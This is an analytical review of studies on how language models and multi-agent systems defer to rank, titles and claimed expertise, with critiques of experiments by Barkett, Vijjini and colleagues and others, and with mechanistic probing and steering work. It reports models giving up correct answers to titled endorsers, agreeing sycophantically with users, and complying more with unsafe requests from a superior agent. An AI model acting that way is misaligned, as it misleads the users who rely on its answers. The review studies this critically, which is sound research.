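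Researchers use Kendall's *W* to compare many rankings at once. It is 0 when there is no overall agreement among the rankings and 1 when they are all the same. Schuster and colleagues report a *W* of 0.74 across their models for the four types of source. This figure measures only how far the models agree with one another, so they could all agree and still rank sources differently from people.

The human ranking should come from the same sources, the same questions and the same kind of response. Surveys of trust in newspapers or governments record ratings, and models' ratings of sources differ from their choices between them. The topic can also affect which source people believe. Schuster and colleagues, whose own results generally rank institutions above individuals, cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans believed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about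 atomic submarines. People also disagree among themselves. If the rankings from two random halves of the human sample have a tau of only 0.8, a model that reaches 0.8 against either half already agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

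## Rank assigned to models that work together

Developers often divide a long job among several AI agents, language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, and give each agent a role such as manager, reviewer or assistant. Two agents that share a task resemble Berger's sergeants and their supposed partners, since each has its own answer to keep or give up. Unlike the sergeants, who already held a rank, an agent has only the rank assigned in its prompt, and the results depend a good deal on how that rank is worded.

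### Senior experts and junior trainees

In each trial of Barkett's experiment, two separate runs of a language model first rated the same film review. Each run then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. The last prompt encouraged each run to take advice, in much the same terms as Berger's instructions.

Some pairs were two runs of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and others combined it with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. In the unequal conditions, the prompts made one partner a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. Each condition had about 500 trials, although the methods chapter lists 50. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each partner moved toward the other's rating.

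| Models | Roles | First partner deferred | Second partner deferred | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24.1 | 59.2 | 35.1 |
| Both GPT-4.1-nano | Equals | 42.5 | 44.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1 | 77.6 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1 | 74.1 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Equals | 75.7 | 77.9 | 2.2 |
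| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 75.8 | 75.4 | −0.4 |

The first row is the clearest result because both partners are the same model, so only the role descriptions can explain why one deferred so much more than the other. The 35-point asymmetry is much larger than the 14 points in Berger's experiment when the sergeants knew that the difference between them was relevant, but the two figures are on different scales. Berger's is a share of disagreements, while Barkett's is a share of all trials, including those in which the partners already agreed.

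One of Barkett's two main conclusions from the table is that language models lack the human habit of carrying status from one domain into another. The evidence is the fourth row, where the weaker model had the senior role and the hierarchy did not reverse. But no condition included a rank that was irrelevant to film reviews, so status generalization could not have occurred. A test would describe one partner as, for example, an air force captain, without mentioning sentiment analysis.

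The failure of a relevant title does not necessarily mean that an irrelevant one would fail too, because the senior title failed only when GPT-3.5-turbo held it. That model deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials whatever its role, so such descriptions may not affect it. A pair of GPT-3.5-turbo models, one senior and one junior, would have shown whether they do, but the experiment did not include one.

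### Whether capability outweighs rank

Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh differences in status. When the roles were equal, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano in 77.9 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to another run of itself in only 44.1 per cent. Barkett attributes this 34-point gap to the effect of facing a more capable partner.

The rate of deference of GPT-4.1-nano, the stronger model, also rose when its partner was the weaker model, from 42.5 to 75.7 per cent. It should have fallen if the models were responding to capability. Among people, Berger's formula predicts that the abler partner keeps an answer far more often than the less able one, but the two models' rates differ by about two points.

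The two models also appear to have had too little information to identify the more capable one. The prompt templates in the thesis have fields for the partner's gender, education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise, but not for the model's name. After that, each model received only a single number from its partner, and a rating of 0.73 reveals very little about the model that produced it.

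Models may not sort one another by type even after long exchanges of text. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents chose a leader or voted members out. The agents came from up to five model families and could send each other messages for 20 rounds or more. When the prompts named every agent's family, the groups split into blocs along those labels, even when the experimenters had shuffled the labels to make them false. Without labels, the blocs barely matched the real families. A model might still notice that a partner is weak without recognising its family, but Barkett's models had far less information to judge by.

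A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often. A model cannot defer when its first rating matches its partner's. Berger's team controlled when the partners disagreed, but Barkett's models rated freely, and the thesis does not report how often their ratings differed.

The confidence intervals, however, give a good indication of how often both partners did the same thing. For two runs of GPT-4.1-nano with equal roles, the 95 per cent interval for the asymmetry runs from 0.4 to 3.0 points. If the partners had moved independently, 500 trials would have given an interval about twelve points wide. The narrower interval means that in about 98 per cent of trials, either both partners moved or neither did. The same calculation gives about 97 per cent for the three mixed conditions in which GPT-4.1-nano was not the senior. The most natural explanation is that both models moved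 whenever they disagreed and stayed put whenever they agreed. The deference rates for equals would then be roughly the disagreement rates, 44 per cent for identical models and 77 per cent for different ones, and capability would not be needed to explain them.

In the first row of the table, the junior trainee deferred in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent for an equal, and Barkett treats this 15-point difference as the pure effect of status. But the role descriptions came before the first rating, so a "senior expert" and a "junior trainee" read the review under different prompts and may have disagreed more often than two partners with the same prompt. If the juniors deferred in nearly every disagreement, as equals seem to have done, the partners disagreed in about 59 per cent of trials. The seniors deferred in 24.1 per cent of all trials, which would be only 24.1/59.2, or 41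 per cent, of the disagreements. For the senior GPT-4.1-nano paired with GPT-3.5-turbo, the same calculation gives 48 per cent.

On this reading, low rank had little effect because the models already deferred almost every time, and high rank made GPT-4.1-nano hold its position about half the time. Barkett reaches the same view for the mixed pairs, where the senior role cut GPT-4.1-nano's deference from 76 to 37 per cent and the junior role left GPT-3.5-turbo's unchanged. The equal pairs, which Berger's experiment lacked, make this comparison possible. A cleaner version would fix the first ratings before assigning the roles and then count only disagreements.

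A label can also change deference without expressing any rank. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The models adopted it in 13.3 per cent of trials when no one was assigned to a group. When the prompt put the model in "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4 per cent if the peers were also blue and 4.2 per cent if they were green. Having a partner with a different label might therefore make a senior expert defer less, but it would have the same effect on a junior trainee, so it cannot explain why one deferred so much more than the other.

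Soffer and colleagues also found that most of these group effects became too small to detect when the models reasoned before answering. Barkett's models could reply only with a number, so it is unclear how much of the asymmetry would remain if they could reason about the review first.

### Bosses and subordinates in conversation

Agents in deployed systems usually exchange arguments, but rarely about a number on a scale. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents roles from 14 workplace hierarchies, such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous-chef. Each agent also had a short personal description, such as a history teacher with a political allegiance. Three human annotators checked 50 sampled pairs and, on average, saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent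 of them.

To measure persuasion, Vijjini and colleagues took the first two turns of existing persuasive dialogues and had the agents continue them. The persuader was the higher-ranked agent in one condition and the lower-ranked agent in the other. They matched the topics to the roles, so that a lab director and a technician argued about science, and dropped three of the 14 pairs because they had no suitable topic for them. GPT-5 then judged whether the listener had been at least partly persuaded, and human annotators agreed with its judgments about 80 per cent of the time.

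The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the persuader succeeded. The last two columns come from a version whose prompt defined authority bias and instructed the agents to avoid it.

| Model | Lower-ranked persuader | Higher-ranked persuader | Lower-ranked, told to avoid bias | Higher-ranked, told to avoid bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 15.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 19.4 | 23.8 |
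| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The higher-ranked persuader did better in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. These gaps are much smaller than Barkett's 35 points, and the prompts contained no statement that one agent's judgment took precedence. Vijjini and colleagues also found that the agents complied somewhat more often with unsafe requests from a superior.

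The design cannot show whether rank changed how the persuader argued or how the listener judged the argument. Only the first two turns were the same in both conditions, and the persuader wrote the rest of its case in its assigned role. An agent playing a principal may argue more confidently than one playing a teacher, and a listener who responds only to the quality of the argument would then favour the principal. There is some evidence that rank changes how agents write. In separate conversations about joint tasks, high-ranking agents running on GPT-4.1 used "we" and "our" more than low-ranking ones (3.7 against 2.9 per cent of their words) and "I" and "my" less. Qwen 2.5 7B showed no such difference but still had one of the larger persuasion gaps, so pronouns are probably not the cause. Giving the listener identical arguments under both titles would separate the two explanations, and testing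 pairs of equal rank would show whether high rank helped the persuader or low rank hurt it.

A lab director may also know more about science than a technician. Because the topics matched the speakers' roles, some extra trust in the senior speaker could be reasonable, so the gap does not measure how much excess weight the models gave to rank.

Vijjini and colleagues report that larger models show smaller gaps in success rate. Between the small and large versions, the gap falls from 6.1 to 1.6 points in Llama, from 4.7 to 1.8 in Qwen and from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. The Llama figures are doubtful. In the paper's breakdown by stage of the conversation, the large version, Llama 3.1 70B, has success rates of 16.9 and 22.5 per cent after five turns, a gap of 5.6 points, and a gap of 5.2 points at the end. If the breakdown is correct, size made little difference in Llama. Mistral's gap changes by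 less than a point, so the evidence for the trend comes mainly from Qwen.

Instructing GPT-5 to avoid authority bias reduced the gap between higher- and lower-ranked speakers from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, mainly by making the listener almost impossible to persuade, whoever was speaking. In log-odds, the higher-ranked speaker's advantage fell from 0.18 to about 0.12, and the second figure is based on very few successful conversations because success rates were below 2 per cent. In Phi-3-Med, the log-odds gap did not shrink at all. Instructing GPT-5 to show a high degree of authority bias gave success rates of 15.5 and 18.0 per cent, nearly the same as with no instruction. The phrase "authority bias" evidently did not work as a control for how much weight the models gave to rank.

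In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini suggests that the models copy the dynamics of the human conversations in their training data. That is plausible, but the persuasion experiment does not test it. The paper's comparison of models at different stages of training is more relevant.

### Kinds of authority

"Senior expert" combines two claims, that the agent outranks its partner and that it knows more. Among people, relevant knowledge should count about four times as much as irrelevant rank. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, come closest to separating them. They used a 1959 classification by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, which distinguishes several sources of one person's power over another. Legitimate power comes from a formal position, referent power from respect or personal appeal, and expert power from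 special knowledge. Choi and colleagues chose three role names for each:

- legitimate: Judge, Foreman, Management
- referent: Supervisor, Leader, Mentor
- expert: Specialist, Expert, Attorney

Two agents then discussed which of two written responses was better. One agent was always "General Public" and spoke first. The other had one of the nine titles, and the two alternated for twelve turns. The prompts were otherwise identical and mentioned neither seniority nor deference. The agents discussed 80 pairs of responses from the FairEval dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Choi and colleagues chose a task without clear correct answers so that agents would not converge just because one of them was right.

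They measured how often the General Public agent's choice matched the one the titled agent made on its first turn. They took a rise in this rate, from before the titled agent had spoken to later turns, as a sign of authority bias. The table averages the rises by the fourth turn, in percentage points, from their results for each role.

| Type of power | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
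|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent roles have more influence than legitimate ones, as psychologists have found among people. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, and on FairEval its expert roles have about five times the effect of its legitimate ones, close to the ratio between the effects of ability and rank in people. DeepSeek R1's results do not fit, because its legitimate roles have as much influence as expert ones on FairEval and more than both other types on Topical-Chat. However, DeepSeek R1 began with agreement of about 80 per cent or more, which left less room for differences to appear.

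A more basic problem with using a rise in agreement as the measure is that two ordinary agents also converge when they talk. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two General Public agents and gave the second speaker a title afterwards, without changing its words. In the untitled conversations, GPT-4o's agreement on FairEval rose 7.5 points, from 91.3 to 98.8 per cent, about as much as it did with the expert and referent roles.

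The titles had a larger effect on initial agreement. On FairEval, the second GPT-4o agent initially chose the same response as the first in 91.3 per cent of cases when both were General Public. Under eight of the nine titles, it did so in only 54 to 74 per cent, although the words attributed to it were the same. (The published row for the ninth title, Management, seems to have the two datasets swapped.) Choi and colleagues infer that authority has influence mainly because titled agents keep to their own view while ordinary agents remain flexible. This agrees with the reading of Barkett's data in which high rank made GPT-4.1-nano stubborn and low rank had little effect.

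The evidence for this is uneven, however. GPT-4o often gave both responses the same score when it had a title, and a tie counts as disagreement if the other agent had a preference. Without those ties, initial agreement on FairEval is 82 to 92 per cent, and much of the difference disappears. On Topical-Chat the difference remains, with agreement at 40 to 62 per cent compared with 72 per cent between ordinary agents. DeepSeek R1 shows a modest drop in agreement on FairEval and no consistent drop on Topical-Chat.

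The influence of titles was also limited when the titled agent had no preference. When the titled GPT-4o agent scored the responses equally, the ordinary agent rarely ended up doing the same. By the fourth turn, agreement in these cases had fallen to zero for every role on FairEval and to 10 per cent or less on Topical-Chat.

### Obeying rank and inferring competence from it

An agent might defer to a senior partner for at least two reasons. It may be following an instruction in its prompt to do so. Or the prompt may mention only the partner's title, and the model may treat that title as a sign that the partner is probably right. Only the second resembles the way people form performance expectations. A model that follows its developer's instructions about rank may have no status bias.

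In Barkett's pilot study, the prompts described the partners' credentials and expertise but did not specify whose judgment took priority, and the asymmetry was 6 points (p = .23). The main experiment added an explicit hierarchy, and the asymmetry rose to 35 points. Barkett concludes that the models respond to stated authority and largely ignore social cues.

The first half of this is convincing, but the second goes too far. A difference of 6 points with a p-value of .23 implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −4 to 16. The pilot is compatible with no effect of credentials and also with one larger than the typical human gap of nine points, so it does not show that the models ignored credentials. Vijjini and colleagues found persuasion gaps in an experiment where no prompt told anyone to defer, which is some evidence that a role can matter without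 such an instruction.

Role names make this distinction harder to draw, though. An agent whose prompt says "you are a junior developer" may defer because it is playing that part, regardless of who it would judge to be right. This is somewhat like the behavior of people in Ridgeway and Nakagawa's experiments who expected to look reasonable if they deferred. A researcher can remove the role-play by giving a title only to the model's partner.

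Newer models also seem to respond more to stated duties than to a senior title. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the chairs who decide whether a scientific conference accepts a paper. An area chair read the paper and four reviews and recommended a decision, and a program chair above it made the final decision. In the key condition, three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, while one detailed review supported it.

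The program chairs sided with the vague majority in 48 per cent of decisions when given only a job title and a description of the task. The rate ranged from 20 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 per cent for GLM-5.3. On average, the models chose the majority's side 17 percentage points more often than when they judged the paper alone. When the prompt listed the duties of the role, including a duty to decide independently, the rate fell to 28 per cent. High rank alone did not make these agents resist their subordinates, although it apparently did so for GPT-4.1-nano. Xie and colleagues also cite experiments by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which adding a "CEO hierarchy" to the prompts of agents building games made little difference.

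When three detailed reviews supported the real decision, the list of duties reduced the chairs' agreement with them from 99 to 91 per cent. The list also did little to make the program chairs overrule the agents below them. Even when the prompt told them to override recommendations that merely counted votes, they agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 decisions. This agreement may not be deference, since both chairs read the same paper and reviews. Because every agent had a title, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the title.

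A modified version of Barkett's experiment could test whether models defer because they are told to or because they infer competence from a title. One change would be to keep the titles but replace the sentence about precedence with one giving both partners an equal say, so that any remaining asymmetry could not come from an instruction to defer. Another would be to show the two ratings and titles to a third model outside the pair and ask which rating is closer to the truth. If the partners defer only because the prompt requires it, the third model should not prefer the senior expert's rating. If it does, it is treating the title as evidence of competence, because it has no superior to obey.

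## Titles and levels of expertise attached to a claim

Researchers can rule out role-play by attaching a title to a claim and giving the model no rank of its own. The model answers a question from a prompt with or without a sentence about what a professor, a physician or a student thinks.

### From student to physician

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The multiple-choice questions came from AQuA-RAT (algebra), LEXam (law), and MedMCQA and MedQA (medicine). After each question, one line stated which answer a person thought was right, without giving reasons. The person had one of four levels of expertise in the subject, which in medicine were first-year medical student, third-year medical student, chief medical resident and board-certified physician. At each level,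 the person endorsed the correct answer in one version of the prompt and a wrong answer in another.

DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got 54.3 per cent of the MedQA questions right when no one endorsed an answer. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when the first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, 3.3 when the third-year student did, 9.3 when the chief resident did and 35.6 when the physician did. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident. The table shows the changes in MedQA accuracy, in points, for this and five other models.

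| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Student right | Physician right | Student wrong | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54.3 | −12.7 | +38.1 | −1.9 | −35.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3 | −8.3 | +27.3 | +2.4 | −22.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 52.3 | +6.2 | +39.3 | +18.1 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3 | −3.5 | +62.6 | +4.2 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 25.7 | +30.9 | +73.6 | +22.0 | −17.4 |
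| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 27.7 | +46.6 | +67.9 | −7.4 | −18.5 |

The physician has more influence than the first-year student in all six cases. Mammen and colleagues report that influence rises steadily with expertise across models and datasets, but several of their results don't fit that pattern. On the algebra problems, Llama-3.1-8B was equally accurate whether a professor endorsed the right answer or a wrong one, so it can't have been following the professor. The same was true for the undergraduate and the graduate student. On MedQA, Phi-4's accuracy differed by only a tenth of a point depending on whether a third-year student endorsed the right answer or a wrong one. On the law questions, Gemma-3-12B followed a third-year law student slightly more than a law clerk.

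Some of the changes from the baseline are also hard to interpret. Three of the six models in the table start close to 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. A wrong endorsement from a student raises Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy by 22 points. Ruling out the student's answer would take a guesser only from 25 to 33 per cent, so the extra line probably helped the model in some other way, perhaps by making the expected form of the answer clearer. Comparing the endorsers with each other is safer because their prompts differ only in the title. When both are wrong, accuracy is 9 to 39 points lower with the physician than with the student.

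The baselines are probably low because the experimenters read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models write anything first. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but the reasoning models they tested could not reason before answering.

When the first-year student endorsed the correct answer, accuracy fell in three of the six models. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B lost 12.7 points when the student was right and only 1.9 when the student was wrong, which suggests that it moved away from whatever the student endorsed. This is odd because a first-year medical student should do at least as well as chance on medical questions. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, models moved toward an endorsed answer even when the endorser was a dog.

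### Is the gradient reasonable?

A physician knows more medicine than a student, so a model should give the physician's answer more weight. The loss of accuracy after a wrong endorsement doesn't show that this weight is too great, since the model had no way to identify which endorsements were wrong.

Whether the model benefits from a physician's advice depends on how often the physician is right. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B gains 38.1 points when the physician is right and loses 35.6 when the physician is wrong. If the physician is right with probability *r*, the expected change is 38.1*r* − 35.6(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* exceeds 0.48. Most physicians would surely be right more often than that on medical exam questions, so their advice would help this model on average. This assumes that a real physician's errors would hurt the model's performance about as much as the wrong answers in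 the experiment did.

The small effect of a chief resident's endorsement is harder to explain. Chief residents have finished medical school and recently studied for the licensing exams that supply MedQA's questions, so they may well do as well on them as a physician who took the exams twenty years ago. Yet the resident's endorsement adds 11.6 points when right and subtracts 9.3 when wrong, about a quarter to a third of the physician's effect. If both were right 80 per cent of the time, the physician's endorsements would add a net 23 points and the resident's 7. The model therefore gives either too much weight to physicians or too little to residents, and the second seems at least as likely. The effect of an endorsement jumps at full professional status more than it rises steadily with knowledge. The jump is even larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where a right endorsement adds 2.6 points from the resident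 and 62.6 from the physician.

We can't calculate the excess weight without an accuracy rate for each kind of endorser. The large difference between two groups with similar knowledge is the best sign in these data that some of that weight comes from the title itself.

### The same argument with and without an expert label

The endorsers in that experiment gave no reasons, so the model had only the title to rely on. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models much more information. Each model saw a yes-or-no question and an excerpt that should answer it, taken from a medical abstract, a scientific abstract or a contract. Another AI assistant then disagreed with the model's initial answer. In the most controlled version of the test, the assistant always gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in whether they described the assistant as specialised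 in the domain.

The label increased reversals by 4.8 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the increases ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 points, with a pooled estimate of 2.0 (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 3.3). Expertise therefore still matters when the argument is the same, but much less than the difference between a student and a physician did. The excerpt is one likely reason, because a model that can check the answer relies less on its source. The comparison is also narrower, because the baseline is an assistant with no stated expertise rather than a first-year student.

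GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 19.7 points in this test when an "expert" disagreed with it, but the design makes a loss almost inevitable. The assistant labelled as an expert always contradicts the model, and the model's first answer was right 92 per cent of the time, so the "expert" was right in only 8 per cent of cases, far less often than a real specialist would be. The increase in reversals shows that the label has an effect, but the loss of accuracy is weak evidence of whether that effect is too large.

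Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, report a similar preference on three datasets of yes-or-no and ethical questions. Models shifted more toward an answer when human experts gave it than when friends or other language models did. When a human and another model disagreed, most revisions moved toward the human if the prompt called that person an expert, and toward the other model if it called the person a friend. The opinions were uninformative on average, but here too the models could not have detected this.

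### Verified sources and users who claim expertise

The person asking the question can also claim expertise. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared two ways of endorsing the same wrong answer to a two-option trivia question. In one, a note before the question attributed the answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user wrote after the question, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the wrong option.

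With the verified-source note, seven of the eight models changed 45 to 88 per cent of their initially correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 0.6 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points each endorsement added to the rate of wrong answers in the five models for which Kumar and Chopra give both figures.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
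| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The two effects were closer in size in the other models. The user's effect was 85 per cent of the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75 per cent in OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

These figures don't isolate the effect of status. "Verified" implies that someone has checked the answer, which is good evidence if true, while "pretty sure" admits some doubt. The endorsement also appears in a different position. In a later test, Kumar and Chopra used the same sentence for both claims and changed only the description of the speaker, from "a verified expert source" to "the user". The gap in compliance was 20 points in Qwen3.5, 50 in GPT-OSS and 34 in OLMo-3.1. This was about two fifths smaller than with more natural wording, so phrasing accounted for some of the original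 difference.

The word "verified" also seems to matter more than a gradual increase in authority. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time when one source tentatively suggested it, 21 per cent when the note was more assertive, and about 66 per cent with either phrasing that mentioned a verified source.

In other experiments, too, users gained little by claiming expertise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had users endorse wrong answers to exam questions and describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts. They also tested a third-person version, in which the same description applied to someone else. They conclude that expertise has a negligible effect, and their first-person results mostly support this. The table shows how often each model agreed with the wrong answer, in per cent.

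| Model | User, beginner | User, advanced | Third party, beginner | Third party, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

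When the endorser was a third party rather than the user, the advanced expert had more influence than the beginner in five of the seven models, by 6 to 11 points in four of them. Overall, the models agreed with users more often than with third parties, but expertise affected their agreement with third parties more. This largely reconciles Wang and colleagues' conclusion with the results for students and physicians, who were always third parties.

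Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same contrast in tests of 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. Accuracy varied by no more than 2 points across the levels of expertise users claimed, but it was 16 points lower when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an unnamed expert in the area than when it gave no opinion.

Anyone can claim to be an expert, so discounting the claim may be sensible. But people also agree with others to seem reasonable, and a model might have learned to agree with users for a similar reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet). They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted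 the answers by about the same amount in both cases, so the models probably weren't responding to how they expected the user to react.

The same four models adopted false claims more often from credible outside sources than from users. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The sources' influence varied widely between models. In a test that included both helpful and misleading suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the position of a trustworthy source 98 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 27 per cent.

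### Where the endorsed answer takes over

Some researchers have looked inside models to find out how a title changes an answer. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, for every piece of the text, and the next layer takes these as input. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next word.

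The logit lens applies a model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used it on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with MedQA questions and the same four medical titles. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, that answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen, and then stayed ahead. Joswin and colleagues call these late layers, although Llama's is near the middle. In Gemma, endorsements from the lower-ranked people produced no such crossover.

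The location is probably not specific to authority. Wang and colleagues found a turning point at about layer 19 in the same Llama model when a user gave a wrong opinion without claiming any expertise. A title may therefore strengthen a more general process in which an answer suggested in the prompt replaces the model's own.

### Whether the correct answer is erased

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the physician's endorsement erases the correct answer from the model's internal representation. Their evidence comes from probes, small programs trained to read specific information from a model's activations. They trained the probes to identify the correct option letter on prompts without any endorsement, then applied them to prompts in which a physician endorsed a wrong answer. On questions where Gemma changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about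 5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent that guessing would give.

A score that far below chance is a reason to doubt the claim, because the probe should have been right about a quarter of the time if the activations contained no information about the answer. Joswin and colleagues suggest that the endorsed answer is now encoded where the probe reads the correct one. That is plausible, but it shows replacement only in that place, and the correct answer could still be encoded elsewhere.

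A simpler explanation is that the probes may have been reading the answer the model was about to give. The analysis included only questions that the model originally answered correctly, so without an endorsement, that answer was also the correct one. A probe that read the upcoming answer could score above 90 per cent on those prompts, then fail whenever the model switched to a wrong answer. It would also succeed whenever the model kept the correct answer despite the physician's endorsement of a wrong one, which is what happened. A fairer test would train new probes on prompts that include the wrong endorsement and check whether they could still recover the correct answer, including from other layers and other parts of the text.

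The models' written reasoning gives some evidence against erasure. In one example, Gemma correctly worked out which urine values to expect in a patient with untreated diabetes, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them. The relevant knowledge was clearly still available. In another, however, Qwen3-8B misidentified a disease that it had recognised without the endorsement, and its new diagnosis supported the physician's answer. Failed probes don't show whether knowledge was erased or overridden, and "overridden" is the safer description.

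### Steering and removing an authority direction

A direction is a particular pattern in the activations. Researchers often find one by averaging the activations from two kinds of prompt and subtracting one average from the other. They can then add the direction while the model processes a new prompt, which is called steering, or remove it. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction of length one, removal replaces *h* with

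*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged.

For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the model's activations without an endorsement from its activations with the physician's endorsement. Adding this difference back to the activations without an endorsement produced the physician's answer in 63 to 82 per cent of cases. Adding the average difference over all questions did so in 7 per cent of cases or less, no better than a random direction. An average difference between the physician and the first-year student also had almost no effect. They conclude that the authority signal depends on the question and that no general direction for trusting a source more can be extracted.

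Kumar and Chopra got a very different result, though the two experiments differ in several ways. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with a verified source's wrong endorsement and prompts with no endorsement, and removed this direction. Compliance with the source fell by 70 points in Qwen3.5, 78 in GPT-OSS and 64 in OLMo-3.1. Removing a direction fitted to the user who claimed expertise changed compliance with the source by at most 11 points.

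| | Joswin and colleagues | Kumar and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 to 9 billion parameters | 20 to 32 billion parameters |
| Task | Medical questions, four options | Trivia, two options |
| Endorser | Physician or medical student | Verified source |
| Layer | Where the endorsed answer takes the lead | 5 of 64, 16 of 24 or 22 of 64 |
| Main intervention | Adding a direction | Removing a direction |

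The most important difference may be that averaging removes most of the information about which letter was endorsed. In Joswin and colleagues' experiment, adding one question's difference to that question's activations recreates the activations from the physician's prompt at that point, which already favour a particular letter, such as B. Averaging over questions mixes endorsements of A, B, C and D, so the parts that favour each letter largely cancel. The averaged direction might still represent "trust this person", but adding it at a layer where the endorsed answer is already ahead may be too late to have much effect. Adding it several layers earlier would test this explanation.

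A direction needs to encode less for removal to work than for addition, because the endorsed answer is already in the prompt and the intervention only has to weaken whatever makes the model adopt it. Kumar and Chopra also tried adding an averaged direction to prompts with no endorsement, and this overturned 16 to 59 per cent of correct answers in four of their five model families. Their questions had only two options, so any push away from the correct answer led to the wrong one, and the direction didn't have to specify an answer, as it would with four options.

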